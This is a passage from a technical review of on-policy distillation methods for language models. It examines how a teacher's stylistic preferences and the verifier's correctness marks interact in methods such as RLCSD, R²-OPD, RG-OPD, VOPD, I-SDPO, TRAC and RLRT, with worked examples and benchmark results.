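In mathematics, GRPO without a teacher beat all the older methods, and RLCSD beat GRPO by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. On logic puzzles, RLCSD beat GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points, but each average has a standard error of about two points because three of the four puzzle sets have only 100 questions and each model answered each question once.

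The best evidence for the subtraction is that the 4-billion-parameter model scored below GRPO without it. When the model was given only correct solutions and everything else stayed the same, it averaged 74.8 in mathematics and 61.5 in logic, both lower than GRPO's averages. Adding the subtraction to two of the older methods also raised their mathematics averages by 1.0 and 1.4 points, with smaller gains in logic. Scoring with the extra solutions takes only 14 seconds of an 892-second training step.

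The improvement may not come from removing style. The subtraction also cancels anything else that correct and wrong solutions share, including sound intermediate steps, and it adds information about the student's typical mistakes. A cleaner experiment would delete only the style tokens from the signal.

The subtraction can't be used with an ordinary external teacher, because that teacher isn't given the solution. For that case, Pan, Tao and colleagues suggest making a list, before training, of the tokens with the greatest divergence. They compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers, a standard instruction-tuned model and a base model after GRPO, for a 1.7-billion-parameter base student. The instruction-tuned teacher was slightly better at mathematics, averaging 34.9 against 32.5, but its student reached 15.7, while the GRPO teacher's student reached 20.7. The instruction-tuned teacher's list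 contained "The", "If", "Thus" and paragraph breaks, while the GRPO teacher's list had digits, brackets and the word "subsets". Li and colleagues had seen the same ranking with this pairing and attributed it to compatible "thinking patterns".

But the top entry on the instruction-tuned teacher's list is the end-of-text token, with a divergence of 29.2. This is the end-token mismatch described in the previous section, which can ruin a training run by itself. The student's weaker performance may be due as much to this mismatch as to its teacher's connectives. Testing this would require an experiment with aligned end tokens.

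### What the teacher is shown

If the stylistic part of the signal comes from the privileged material, changing that material should change how the student develops. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks. The teacher's privileged material was a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question. Each kind came from a larger model or from the model itself, with or without a check for correctness in the second case, which made nine versions for each task.

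Reverse KL was used to measure how far each student had moved from the original model. With the source of the material fixed, the kind of material that moved the student furthest typically moved it 7.2 times as far per token as the kind that moved it least. With the kind of material fixed, changing the source changed the distance by a factor of only 1.4. Over whole responses, the ratios were 2.8 for kind of material and 1.25 for source. Changes to the model's parameters showed the same pattern. Two students were more alike if their teachers saw the same kind of material than if their teachers saw material from the same source.

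This measures all drift, including useful learning. The largest value per token, 4.10, came from worked solutions to logical proofs, after which the student's responses were only about five tokens long. Accuracy on that task also improved the most in the study, by up to 49.5 points. On hard mathematics problems, worked solutions from the larger model lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Rephrased questions caused the least drift there but gave the student no clear benefit. Each version had only one training run, so these patterns are worth checking in one's own setting.

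For developers, changing what the privileged teacher sees is likely to matter more than finding a better author for that material. How far a model has moved from the original doesn't show whether the change was useful.

### Whether inherited style does harm

Some writing habits clearly don't matter much. Zhang, Liao and colleagues' student could stop using "So" or "The" with little loss of accuracy. Backtracking is harder to judge because it can be part of solving the problem. Aneesh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues in which models improved through training on their own answers only if they already had habits such as checking and backtracking.

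One 8-billion-parameter student that had nearly stopped backtracking abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers when a second message told it they were wrong, compared with 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review. It fixed only about 6% of the answers that were wrong. Asking it to consider alternatives more than doubled the rate of backtracking phrases but did not improve accuracy.

The inherited style may be why the model gives up correct answers under pressure, but there is no useful comparison with the original model. That model got only 1.2% of the reactions right, so it had hardly any correct answers to defend. Other language models also give way under pressure. The researchers treat the connection as a hypothesis, which seems right.

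The same traces had a very different effect on a stronger student. After imitating them, a 27-billion-parameter model went from 26.3% accuracy to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% that the teacher scores when it can't see the product. Before training, this model finished its reasoning within the token limit in only 40.8% of cases, and it was right in 54.2% of those. The teacher's brevity, which may have made the small student brittle, probably helped the larger one by letting it finish, although the larger model must have learned some chemistry as well.

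The evidence on diversity is also mixed. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) cites earlier reports that self-distillation can reduce the variety of a model's answers or lock in its use of words like "wait", and that reasoning gets worse in some settings. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* compares forward and reverse KL on an arithmetic task, using students trained on their own text. The two were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but forward KL was clearly better when the student had ten attempts. Reverse KL was the setting that kept the student from switching to Spanish. The choice that best resists a foreign style may therefore also leave the student with fewer ways to solve a problem.

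Copying a teacher's style can also make a student look more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output. Human raters liked the results, but more targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but much less of its knowledge.

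That result comes from the models and data of 2023, and it doesn't mean that imitation teaches only style. All six students in Hu and colleagues' study were more accurate than their starting models, with the average rising from 85.7% to 90.0%. But a subtler version of the problem appears in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, where the students scored better with thinking switched off because they did their thinking anyway. Someone reading only the scores would wrongly conclude that the students had got better at answering directly.

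### What a reader of the reasoning can rely on

People who oversee a model may use its reasoning to judge whether to trust an answer, and a style inherited from a teacher can make this harder. Long reasoning normally suggests a hard problem, but after imitation, length was a less reliable sign of how hard humans find a problem. Hu and colleagues warn of "a false appearance of competence".

In the chemistry study, the teacher explained answers it already had. The 8-billion-parameter student learned to write in the same direct way about answers it did not have, and even at the end of training it was right only 42.8% of the time. In one trace, the teacher named the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts but gave the correct product. The researchers kept this trace in the training data because a check of the final answer can't catch such a mistake.

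The new style also has an advantage, because a trace of about 500 tokens under fixed headings is quicker to check than a 3,900-token trace in which the model keeps reconsidering. If the reasoning is otherwise sound, a reader may well find an error sooner.

For coding agents, a record of actions may be safer to rely on than the agent's own account. Oderinwale tried to predict whether an attempt had succeeded by finding the most similar other attempt. Matching on the structure of the actions gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.347, while matching on written plans gave 0.155, within the range of 0.13 to 0.24 for random choices. These results concern agents in general, not distilled ones. Testing whether a teacher makes reasoning easier or harder to oversee would require planting errors in traces from before and after distillation and counting how many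 of them people catch.

### A rewriting test

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much a teacher's score depends on style. The following test is an inference from the evidence above, and none of these studies ran it.

1. Collect correct and wrong solutions that the student wrote to the same problems.
2. Rewrite each correct solution in another style without changing its steps or numbers. Change one thing at a time, such as the connectives or the layout, and check that the reasoning survived.
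3. Compute the teacher's total log-probability for the original and for the rewritten version. The fall is the price of the style.
4. Compare that fall with the gap in score between correct and wrong solutions written in the same style.

Suppose a teacher scores a one-line solution to 17 × 24, ending with "Therefore 408", by its log-probability. The teacher gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.95 and "So" 0.05, and it gives the correct partial product, 68, a probability of 0.9 and the incorrect 58 a probability of 0.1. If everything else is equally likely in each version, replacing "Therefore" with "So" lowers the score by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and replacing 68 with 58 lowers it by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The penalty for the change in style is 1.3 times the penalty for the error, so a wrong solution with "Therefore" scores higher than a correct one with "So".

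Some falls in log-probability will come from the rewriting itself, because edited text can be awkward. To correct for this, an experimenter can have the same program or model rewrite some solutions without changing their style, then subtract the average fall for those. The versions should also be about equally long, since a total log-probability favours shorter text. A change of method, such as using 17 × 25, needs a separate comparison because it changes the steps as well as the wording. With a privileged teacher, it helps to repeat the test after showing the teacher a wrong solution. RLCSD would subtract the part of the fall that stays the same.

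Even when the teacher's score strongly favours a style, the student may not adopt it. The Spanish-writing teacher would probably do very badly on this test, yet reverse KL left its student writing mostly English. It therefore makes sense to test styles that the student already uses some of the time, then count the same features in its correct answers before and after a short training run. A second run with the verifier alone is needed for comparison, because rewards for correct answers can change a student's style even without a teacher.

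## Letting correctness decide when the teacher counts

A teacher may give a low score to a rollout that a verifier marks correct, or a high score to one it marks wrong. For example, a student may solve 17 × 24 by subtraction and get 408, but score low with a teacher that would have split 24 into 20 and 4. The teacher term then discourages a solution that works. If the student gets 398 in wording to which the teacher assigns high probability, the teacher term does little to discourage the error. Adding a reward for correctness to the loss doesn't change the teacher term, so the two signals still conflict. Several methods from 2026 use the verifier's marks to decide how much the teacher counts for each token, rollout or problem.

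### When moving towards the teacher lowers the reward

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, work out what happens when a student moves slightly towards its teacher at one point in a response. They change only the probabilities of the next token and assume that the student writes the rest as before. Let R be the log-ratio of a possible next token, and Q the probability that the student reaches the right answer after choosing it. At the start of the move,

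- reverse KL falls at the rate Var(R)
- expected reward changes at the rate Cov(R, Q)

where the variance and covariance are over the student's own choices. The variance is positive unless the two models already agree, so the student gets closer to the teacher. But the covariance is negative if the teacher favours tokens after which this particular student tends to fail.

Suppose the student opens with "17 × 20" and "17 × 25" equally often, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student reaches 408 in 60% of cases after the first opening, because it sometimes gets 17 × 4 wrong, and in 90% of cases after the second. The covariance is −0.16. If the student matched the teacher's probabilities for the two openings, its success rate would fall from 75% to 63%, while the reverse KL at that token would fall from 0.51 to zero. The teacher's preference may still be sensible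 for the teacher, which multiplies reliably. For the choice between 68 and 58, with the earlier success rates of 95% and 25%, the covariance is +0.38, and moving towards the teacher helps.

If the choice between the two openings were purely stylistic, both would work equally often and the covariance would be zero. The reward would then push the student neither toward the teacher's preference nor away from it, but adopting that preference would still lower the reverse KL.

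Measuring Q directly would take many rollouts from the same point. Xu, Su and colleagues' method, R²-OPD, uses the rollout's final mark as rough evidence instead. Let z be +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one, and let m be the median size of the log-ratios in the rollout. Each log-ratio R gets the weight

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · z · R / m))

where s controls how much the weights differ. The method then multiplies all the weighted log-ratios in a rollout by a common factor, so that their sizes add up to the same total as before. In a correct rollout, the teacher's encouragement gains weight relative to its discouragement, and in a wrong rollout the opposite happens. No log-ratio changes sign or disappears.

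The experiments use s = 0.001, which looks negligible. With a median of 0.1, it would leave all the weights in the example below between 0.49 and 0.51. But both models are nearly certain of most tokens, so the median can be tiny. With a median of 0.001, the weights are:

| Token | Log-ratio | Weight in a correct rollout | Weight in a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 instead of 68 | −1.61 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
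| "So" instead of "Therefore" | −2.89 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two weights for a token always add up to 1. If "So" appears equally often in correct and wrong rollouts, the total pressure against it is therefore the same as with equal weights, apart from the effect of the rescaling. If the student writes 58 and then fixes the mistake in time, the method also weakens the teacher's justified correction.

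Xu, Su and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Over three runs, the student averaged 42.7 on seven mathematics benchmarks with ordinary distillation and 46.2 with R²-OPD, close to the teacher's 46.4. OPDVR, an earlier method that drops every correction that conflicts with the mark, reached 45.0. For a 4-billion-parameter student, trained once with each method, R²-OPD raised the average from 48.4 to 50.8.

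Correctness may explain only about half of the improvement. In a control run, the researchers shuffled the correctness marks between rollouts, so the weights no longer depended on whether a rollout was right. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the three benchmarks used for this test. Full R²-OPD beat ordinary distillation by about 3.2 points on the same benchmarks, so the shuffled version kept almost half of the gain. The control was run only once, but the result suggests that redistributing weight among tokens also helps for some reason other than correctness.

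### Leaving out rollouts when the signals conflict

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a simpler rule, which they call RG-OPD. Let A be a rollout's GRPO advantage, and let L_T and L_S be the total log-probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. Then

gate = 1 if (A > 0 and L_T > L_S) or (A ≤ 0 and L_T < L_S), and 0 otherwise

A developer can also require a minimum difference between L_T and L_S, which is zero by default. The student learns from the teacher only on rollouts with a gate of 1, through reverse KL over the student's 50 most likely tokens at each position. Four rollouts show the possible cases:

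| Rollout | Mark | L_S | L_T | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | −13 | −9 | 1 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408 | 1 | −12 | −14 | 0 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −13 | −10 | 0 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 418 | 0 | −11 | −16 | 1 |

The advantages are +1 for the first two rollouts and −1 for the others. The teacher scores the third rollout highly because its method and wording outweigh the error. The gate removes that rollout and the correct subtraction solution.

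Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the student's average score on six benchmarks was 42.7 before training, 44.02 with plain reverse KL and 46.94 with the gate. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 52.12 to 48.60 with the gate and 46.28 without it. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.74 with the gate and 50.90 without it. The paper's text describes this as a 6.8-point gain over reverse KL, but the difference is 2.8 points; 6.8 points is the gated student's gain from the longer limit. The comparison also lacks a student trained on the verifier's marks alone, so it doesn't show whether adding the teacher improved the results.

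The threshold of zero is a problem for long responses. On the student's own samples, L_T − L_S is normally negative. At an average log-ratio of −0.1 per token, a 1,000-token response has a difference of −100, so few correct responses will be above zero. The student then learns from the teacher almost only on wrong answers. In the experiments, the share of tokens that passed the gate fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking gap between the models, but an increase in correct rollouts would have the same effect.

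*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes almost the same gate, using the average log-ratio and the sign of the mark. Dividing the total log-ratio by length doesn't change its sign, so the same obstacle remains for correct rollouts that are long.

### Measuring agreement within a group

VOPD, the method of Shi and colleagues, compares rollouts with each other instead of using a fixed threshold. Within each group, it computes c, the correlation between the rollouts' implicit rewards and the verifier's marks.

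At the start of training the reference policy is the student itself, so the implicit rewards of the four rollouts above are L_T − L_S, or 4, −2, 3 and −5. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is 3.67. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the teacher's advantages, and the average product of these with the verifier's advantages is

c = (1.09 − 0.54 − 0.82 + 1.36) / 4 = 0.27

The teacher and the verifier agree weakly. Multiplying the teacher's advantages by c gives the best approximation to the verifier's advantages that uses only the teacher's scores. Shi and colleagues call this a projection:

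| Rollout | Verifier's advantage | Projected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, teacher's method | +1 | +0.30 |
| Correct, subtraction | +1 | −0.15 |
| Wrong, favoured by the teacher | −1 | +0.22 |
| Wrong, disfavoured by the teacher | −1 | −0.37 |

The projected advantage is still negative for the correct subtraction solution and positive for a wrong one. With a single number per group, the method can strengthen, weaken or reverse the teacher's ranking, but it can't otherwise change the order. But the signal also covers tokens the student never sampled, because the teacher's implicit reward is defined for every token in the vocabulary.

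VOPD adds this signal to ordinary distillation, which is equivalent to distilling towards a shifted target:

target ∝ π_T^(1 + 0.25c) · π_ref^(−0.25c)

When c = 0, the target is the teacher. A positive c puts the target beyond the teacher, as in G-OPD, and a negative c puts it between the teacher and the reference policy.

In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, VOPD had the highest average on eight mathematics benchmarks:

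| Student | Distillation | With GRPO added | Fixed shift past the teacher | VOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.9 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| 4B | 64.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66.4 |

For the smaller student, a fixed shift that does not depend on the marks accounts for more than half of the improvement over ordinary distillation. Adapting the shift to each problem adds about one point for both students. During training, c was positive on average but varied widely between problems, so there is reason to measure it for each group. The method needs a frozen reference model in memory and one more forward pass over each batch.

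### Giving the teacher a smaller role

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, limit what the teacher can say about a whole response. They start with the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, d = π_T − π, and subtract its average over the student's choices. For a sampled token a, this gives

local advantage = d(a) − Σ π(v) · d(v)

The method then subtracts the response's average local advantage from each token's local advantage, multiplies the result by 10 and adds it to the verifier's advantage. The teacher's contributions therefore average zero within each response, so they move credit between tokens without changing the average credit, which the verifier sets.

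The local advantage treats a confident habit more gently than the log-ratio does. Suppose "Therefore" is the only alternative to "So":

| Token | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | Local advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.40 |
| "So" | 0.9 | 0.05 | −2.89 | −0.17 |

The arithmetic mistake now gets the larger penalty. Subtracting the average from the log-ratios would also rank the mistake as worse. But the word's penalty is small only because the student rarely chooses the alternative, "So". If the student chose "So" half the time, the word's local advantage would be −0.45, worse than that of the mistake. Even its current advantage of −0.17 becomes −1.7 after multiplication by 10, enough to outweigh a verifier's advantage of +0.58.

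With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, Residual Advantage raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 27.5 with GRPO to 29.9. Distillation alone also reached 27.5. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the average rose from 35.8 to 37.6. These figures are averages of three runs. The method also improved every benchmark when the researchers replaced GRPO with a related algorithm. For the 4-billion-parameter student, centring the teacher's term within the response contributed only about half a point, while comparing each token with the student's alternatives contributed about two. More guidance from the same teacher can make a student worse. When Chen and Pang also rewarded the teacher's top-ranked token wherever the student hadn't chosen it, the average fell by about two points.

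*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher only when every rollout in a group is wrong, which leaves GRPO with no correct rollout to compare with the others. If any rollout succeeds, the method trains on the whole group with GRPO instead. The teacher is a running average of the student that also sees the correct solution. With 16 rollouts per group, a student that solves a problem 10% of the time gets the teacher's help on 18.5% of groups, and one that solves it 30% of the time gets help on 0.3%.

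They justify this withdrawal with a simple model in which both the reward loss and the teacher loss are quadratic. If the teacher term has a constant weight w relative to the reward, training settles w/(1 + w) of the way from the best student to the teacher's optimum. At w = 0.25, that is one fifth of the way. Reducing w closes the gap to the best student, but more training does not. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say the two optima can differ when, for example, the teacher favors one of several valid reasoning styles.

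On science questions in four fields, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% with GRPO, 65.7% with self-distillation on every rollout and 70.3% with I-SDPO. Sending each wrong rollout to the teacher separately, even when another rollout in the group was right, gave 66.0%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because I-SDPO averaged 68.2% in a second comparison in the paper, apparently with the same settings, and its average ranged from 66.6% to 70.3% across five settings for the number of teacher tokens retained. But I-SDPO beat the rollout-by-rollout rule at all five settings, by 1.4 to 6.8 points, so keeping groups intact seems to help.

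*TRAC* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ordinary log-ratio by three weights between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

- The first weight depends on the problem. It falls as the teacher becomes less certain while reading a reference solution, which Wu and colleagues use as a cheap substitute for testing whether the teacher can solve the problem.
- The second applies to the rollout. A correct rollout gets 1 if its average log-probability under the teacher is higher than the average for the group's wrong rollouts, and 0 otherwise. Wrong rollouts have to score below the average for the correct ones.
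- The third applies to the token, and falls as the teacher's entropy rises from 0.2 to 1.5.

The second check suits long responses better than a threshold of zero, because it compares rollouts on the same problem. The third can favour style, because firm habits of wording look like confidence. A teacher that gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.95 and "So" 0.05 has an entropy just below 0.2, so its signal against "So" gets full weight. If the teacher is choosing between numbers and gives 68 a probability of 0.9 and 58 a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.90.

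For an 8-billion-parameter base model, TRAC raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3 with GRPO to 53.6. On the 2024 AIME, GRPO scored 25.6. Adding the unweighted log-ratio raised this to 26.3, and using all three weights raised it to 29.5. Used separately, the problem weight gave 27.9, the rollout weight 27.6 and the token weight 27.0. Each training step took 210 seconds instead of 185.

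### When every rollout is correct

All these methods depend on differences between correct and wrong rollouts, so a problem that the student has mastered is a good test of whether the methods can also control style. If a student is right 90% of the time, a group of four rollouts will contain no wrong answers 66% of the time, and a group of eight 43% of the time. The scores below are comparable only within a row.

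| Method | What correctness changes | Average without it | With it | If every rollout is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²-OPD | Strength of each correction | 42.7 (distillation) | 46.2 | The teacher's preferences keep their direction |
| RG-OPD | Which rollouts the student learns from | 44.0 (distillation) | 46.9 | The gate passes those the teacher disfavours |
| VOPD | Position of the target | 50.9 (distillation) | 53.3 | The target moves past the teacher |
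| Residual Advantage | Average credit of each rollout | 27.5 (GRPO) | 29.9 | The teacher alone divides the credit |
| I-SDPO | Whether the student uses the teacher | 56.7 (GRPO) | 70.3 | The teacher has no influence |
| TRAC | Weight of the teacher's feedback | 50.3 (GRPO) | 53.6 | The check on ranking does not apply |

The RG-OPD entry follows from the condition A ≤ 0 in its formula. When all the marks are equal, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the condition treats every rollout as a failure. The gate then passes exactly the correct solutions to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, and training pulls them towards the teacher. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* fixes this by using the mark in place of the advantage.

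VOPD can't compute a correlation for such a group either, so it treats c as 1. If the teacher writes correct answers in style A nine times as often as in style B, and the reference policy writes both equally often, the target's ratio of A to B is 9^1.25, or about 16 to one, treating each response as a single choice. With four rollouts per group, about 65% of groups in Shi and colleagues' experiments had the same mark for every rollout, and the share of all-correct groups rose during training.

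At this setting, the style preference also remains in groups with both correct and wrong answers, although the verifier's marks can change its strength. At c = 0, VOPD's target has the teacher's ratio of nine to one. At c = −1, the lowest possible value, the ratio is 9^0.75, or about five to one.

A gate that drops a correct but unusual rollout only partly protects it from the teacher's influence, and does not reward it. In the RG-OPD example, the gate drops the subtraction solution but keeps the first rollout, which begins from the same prompt. At the start of the response, the loss pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities for *every* opening, including the 0.1 for "17 × 25". The student therefore becomes less likely to begin a subtraction solution, even though it never trains on the teacher's low score for that solution. Adding a GRPO loss would reward the subtraction solution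 in a mixed group, but it would reward the teacher's method just as much.

The earlier checks on whether a teacher can solve a prompt and rank the student's solutions don't remove a style preference either.

### Rewarding what the teacher did not expect

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, turn the teacher's signal around. Their method, RLRT, uses a privileged teacher. If the student reaches the right answer through a token that this teacher thought unlikely, the token gets extra credit. At full strength, each token's GRPO advantage on a correct rollout is multiplied by

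w = π(token) / π_T(token), limited to between 0 and 2

Wrong rollouts keep their ordinary advantages. The limits here are the loosest that Kim and colleagues tested, and they worked best.

In the GRPO example, three of four rollouts were correct, so each correct one had an advantage of +0.58. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.05, w reaches its limit of 2 and the token's advantage doubles to +1.15. If the student gives the correct product, 68, a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.98, its advantage falls to +0.29.

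Kim and colleagues compared RLRT with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | GRPO | RLRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B base | 31.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 8B base | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 70.4 | 72.0 |

On the two competitions tested with many samples, RLRT stayed ahead of GRPO up to 256 attempts per problem. Where the trained model clearly differed from the original, its new first choice was more than ten times as likely under RLRT as under GRPO to be a token that the original had given a probability below 0.001. This suggests that RLRT does more than repeat the solutions the student already favoured.

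The correctness condition is essential. When Kim and colleagues also applied the reversed weights to wrong rollouts, responses grew longer and more random, and training collapsed after about 40 steps.

Even with the condition, some of the extra credit goes to mistakes. In the rollout where the student wrote 58 and then corrected it, 58 gets w = 2, because a teacher given the solution assigns it a probability of about 0.02. This raises the advantage of 58 to +1.15, four times that of the correct 68. The wrong rollout still penalises 58 by 1.73, but the net penalty over the two rollouts shrinks from 1.15 to 0.58. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that two correct rollouts for the same problem may even follow contradictory reasoning.

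RLRT can also replace the teacher's style with a different one. Kim and colleagues found that the tokens the student chose against the teacher's prediction included many like "wait", "another" and "consider", while the teacher favoured "conclude", "correct" and "final". Some of this hesitation is useful. When they inserted "Wait, let me reconsider" into rollouts on hard problems at the point where student and teacher disagreed most, wrong answers became right about 18% of the time before training and more than 40% of the time after RLRT. But the method gives the same extra credit to a "Wait" that doesn't help, as long as the final answer is right. The experiments cover only mathematics and a teacher that shares the student's parameters, so it is unclear what would happen with an external teacher, whose disagreements may reflect its size or training data.

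### What it costs to protect other correct styles

Another approach is to change the teacher. Chen and Pang's Co-RA variant trains a small set of extra teacher parameters on the student's rollouts, using the verifier's advantages. A correct subtraction solution then becomes more likely under the teacher, so the teacher should penalize it less. Co-RA scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than Residual Advantage. The adapted teachers were 0.8 to 2.3 points worse at solving problems than the original, even though their students improved. Co-RA also requires updating a second model at every step, and a teacher that keeps changing is harder to check.

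*VISTA* (2026) takes a similar approach with a privileged teacher, training it only on rollouts that the verifier accepts and only at the positions where teacher and student disagree most. Training the teacher at every position would quickly make the two models alike and leave the student little to learn. The selected positions should include many stylistic disagreements, since those are often large.

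I-SDPO's rule removes the teacher's influence as soon as the student can solve a problem, without extra computation. But it then provides no token-by-token feedback on problems the student solves only sometimes, where Residual Advantage and TRAC can still use it. It also can't undo a style the student has already learned. RLCSD, the subtraction method from the previous section, keeps the feedback and removes some of its stylistic part, but it needs a privileged teacher and the student's wrong solutions.

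If a developer wants a particular mix of styles, the direct solution is still the explicit reward of β · log 9 from the two-style example. This requires a reliable way to recognise each style and an estimate of how much more likely the teacher is to use one than the other. A simpler first step is to switch off an external teacher whenever every rollout in a group is correct. This follows from the table above, but none of these papers tests it separately. For a student that is right 90% of the time, it would remove the teacher from 43% of groups of eight rollouts. In the other 57%, training would still pull the student towards the teacher's more common style.
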